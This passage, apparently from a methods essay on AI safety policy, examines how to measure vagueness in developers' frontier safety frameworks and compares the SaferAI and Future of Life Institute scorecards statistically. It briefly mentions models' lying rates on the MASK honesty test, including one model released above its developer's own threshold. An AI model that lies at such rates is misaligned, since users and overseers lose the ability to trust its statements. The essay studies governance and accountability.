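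Finally, the researcher can ask coders to list every reading that a competent person could defend before choosing one. In the Codex case, one coder might list only "High cybersecurity is enough" and another only "both conditions are necessary." The researcher then shows each coder the other's reading. If each accepts the other's reading as defensible, the ambiguity is in the text. Coders asked for alternative readings will sometimes invent far-fetched ones, so they should have to quote the words that support each reading and describe a realistic case in which it would change the answer.

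| Control passages | Second coding by the same person | Certainty | Likely cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders disagree here too | Often changes | Any | Careless coding or an unusable rule |
| Coders agree | Stays the same | High | Different understandings of the rule, or an ambiguous text |
| Coders agree | Often changes | Low | A borderline case |

Listing the readings helps with the case in the second row, where the other checks don't separate a problem with the rule from a problem with the text. A low certainty rating can also come from the codebook's own term "vague," so asking coders whether a particular action would keep the commitment helps instead.

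### Precise, strict and complete

A commitment can be precise without being demanding. For example, xAI's former limit on lying in the MASK test was 50 percent, and Gallagher reports that the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent.

The same limit also shows that a number doesn't make every part of a commitment precise. A week after publishing it in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The argument was about the limit's scope, not the score. A coder should check whether anything in the framework supports an exception for coding models. If nothing does, the scope was clear and xAI exceeded its own limit.

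Vague wording can have clear cases too. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. "Material" is vague, but that increase seems clearly to qualify. According to Gallagher, Google first answered that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had conducted further safety evaluations.

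Scorecards heavily reward completeness, which is a property of the whole document. Suppose a scorecard covers ten subjects. Developer A mentions all ten in loose language and earns 25 percent on each, for an average of 25. Developer B covers two, with named tests and numerical thresholds, and earns 90 on both and nothing on the rest, for an average of 18. Developer A ranks higher although all its sentences are vaguer. This ranking is reasonable as a measure of how much of good risk management a framework addresses, but it is wrong as a ranking of clarity.

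Many of SaferAI's low marks are for missing practices rather than vague wording. Stelling and colleagues report a median of zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. They also report that every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Undefined words such as "severe" are part of the reason, but a low mark there can also mean that a company left out some domains. To measure vagueness, a researcher would have to code the published quotations directly.

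The Future of Life Institute's grades also combine precision, completeness and strictness, so a C could result from faults in any of them. In its report, the institute criticizes frameworks for lacking quantitative thresholds, which is mostly about precision, and for lacking independent audits, which is about completeness. It also criticizes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause, which is about strictness.

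The institute's recommendations also suggest that vagueness doesn't explain much of the ranking. The institute tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in nearly the same words to make their thresholds measurable, and tells Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Yet these four companies received four different grades for their frameworks, from B- to C-. Their thresholds may differ in vagueness, but the panel probably graded them differently largely for other reasons.

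### Do the scorecards agree?

If two scorecards measure the same property, they should rank developers similarly. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both scored the frameworks of five developers.

| Developer | SaferAI, total score | Institute, frameworks | Institute, governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st (B-) | 1st (B) |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd (C+) | 2nd (C) |
| Meta | 3rd | 4th (C-) | 4th (D+) |
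| Google DeepMind | 4th | 3rd (C) | 3rd (C-) |
| xAI | 5th | 5th (D) | 5th (F) |

The framework rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks and *n* is the number of developers:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Two developers' ranks differ by one between the two rankings, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those match the institute's order at least this well (the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbors). Another five are equally close to the reverse order, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.08, and even a correlation this high is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

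The result is also sensitive to one-point differences in SaferAI's totals, where Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind and Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI by one point each. Reversing the first pair would raise the correlation to 1.0, and reversing the second would lower it to 0.8.

The scorecards aren't independent either, since the institute took its framework indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI. Two groups that read the same quotations under the same headings will probably reach similar conclusions, whether or not the headings measure anything important. The two groups also scored partly different texts, since SaferAI's published totals predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the institute took into account.

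In the last column of the table, the institute's governance grades rank the five developers in the same order as its framework grades, a correlation of 1.0, even though governance covers subjects such as company structure and whistleblower protection, which have little to do with how a framework is worded. The framework grades therefore match the governance grades slightly better than they match SaferAI's framework scores, where the correlation is 0.9. The match with governance could reflect a halo effect or real differences in overall quality. In either case, the 0.9 correlation doesn't show that both scorecards measure something specific to frameworks, let alone vagueness.

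The one disagreement is hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead partly to Google DeepMind's discretionary phrasing. That phrasing helps explain the contrast with AI Lab Watch's broader ranking, but it explains less about the institute's framework grades, which are supposed to cover the frameworks alone. The panel may have cared less about discretionary phrasing, read newer versions, or given Google DeepMind credit for its wider safety work. The disagreement may also need no explanation, because the gap in SaferAI's totals is only one point.

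A better test would compare measures of vagueness made by different people using different methods. One team could code the share of vague triggers in all twelve frameworks. Another could give new readers the same passages with short descriptions of a developer's conduct, and count how often they disagree about whether the developer kept its commitments. If the codes measure vagueness, readers should disagree most often about the frameworks with the most vague triggers. The codes should also predict those disagreements better than a framework's length or its SaferAI total does. If length predicted them equally well, a word count could replace the hand coding.
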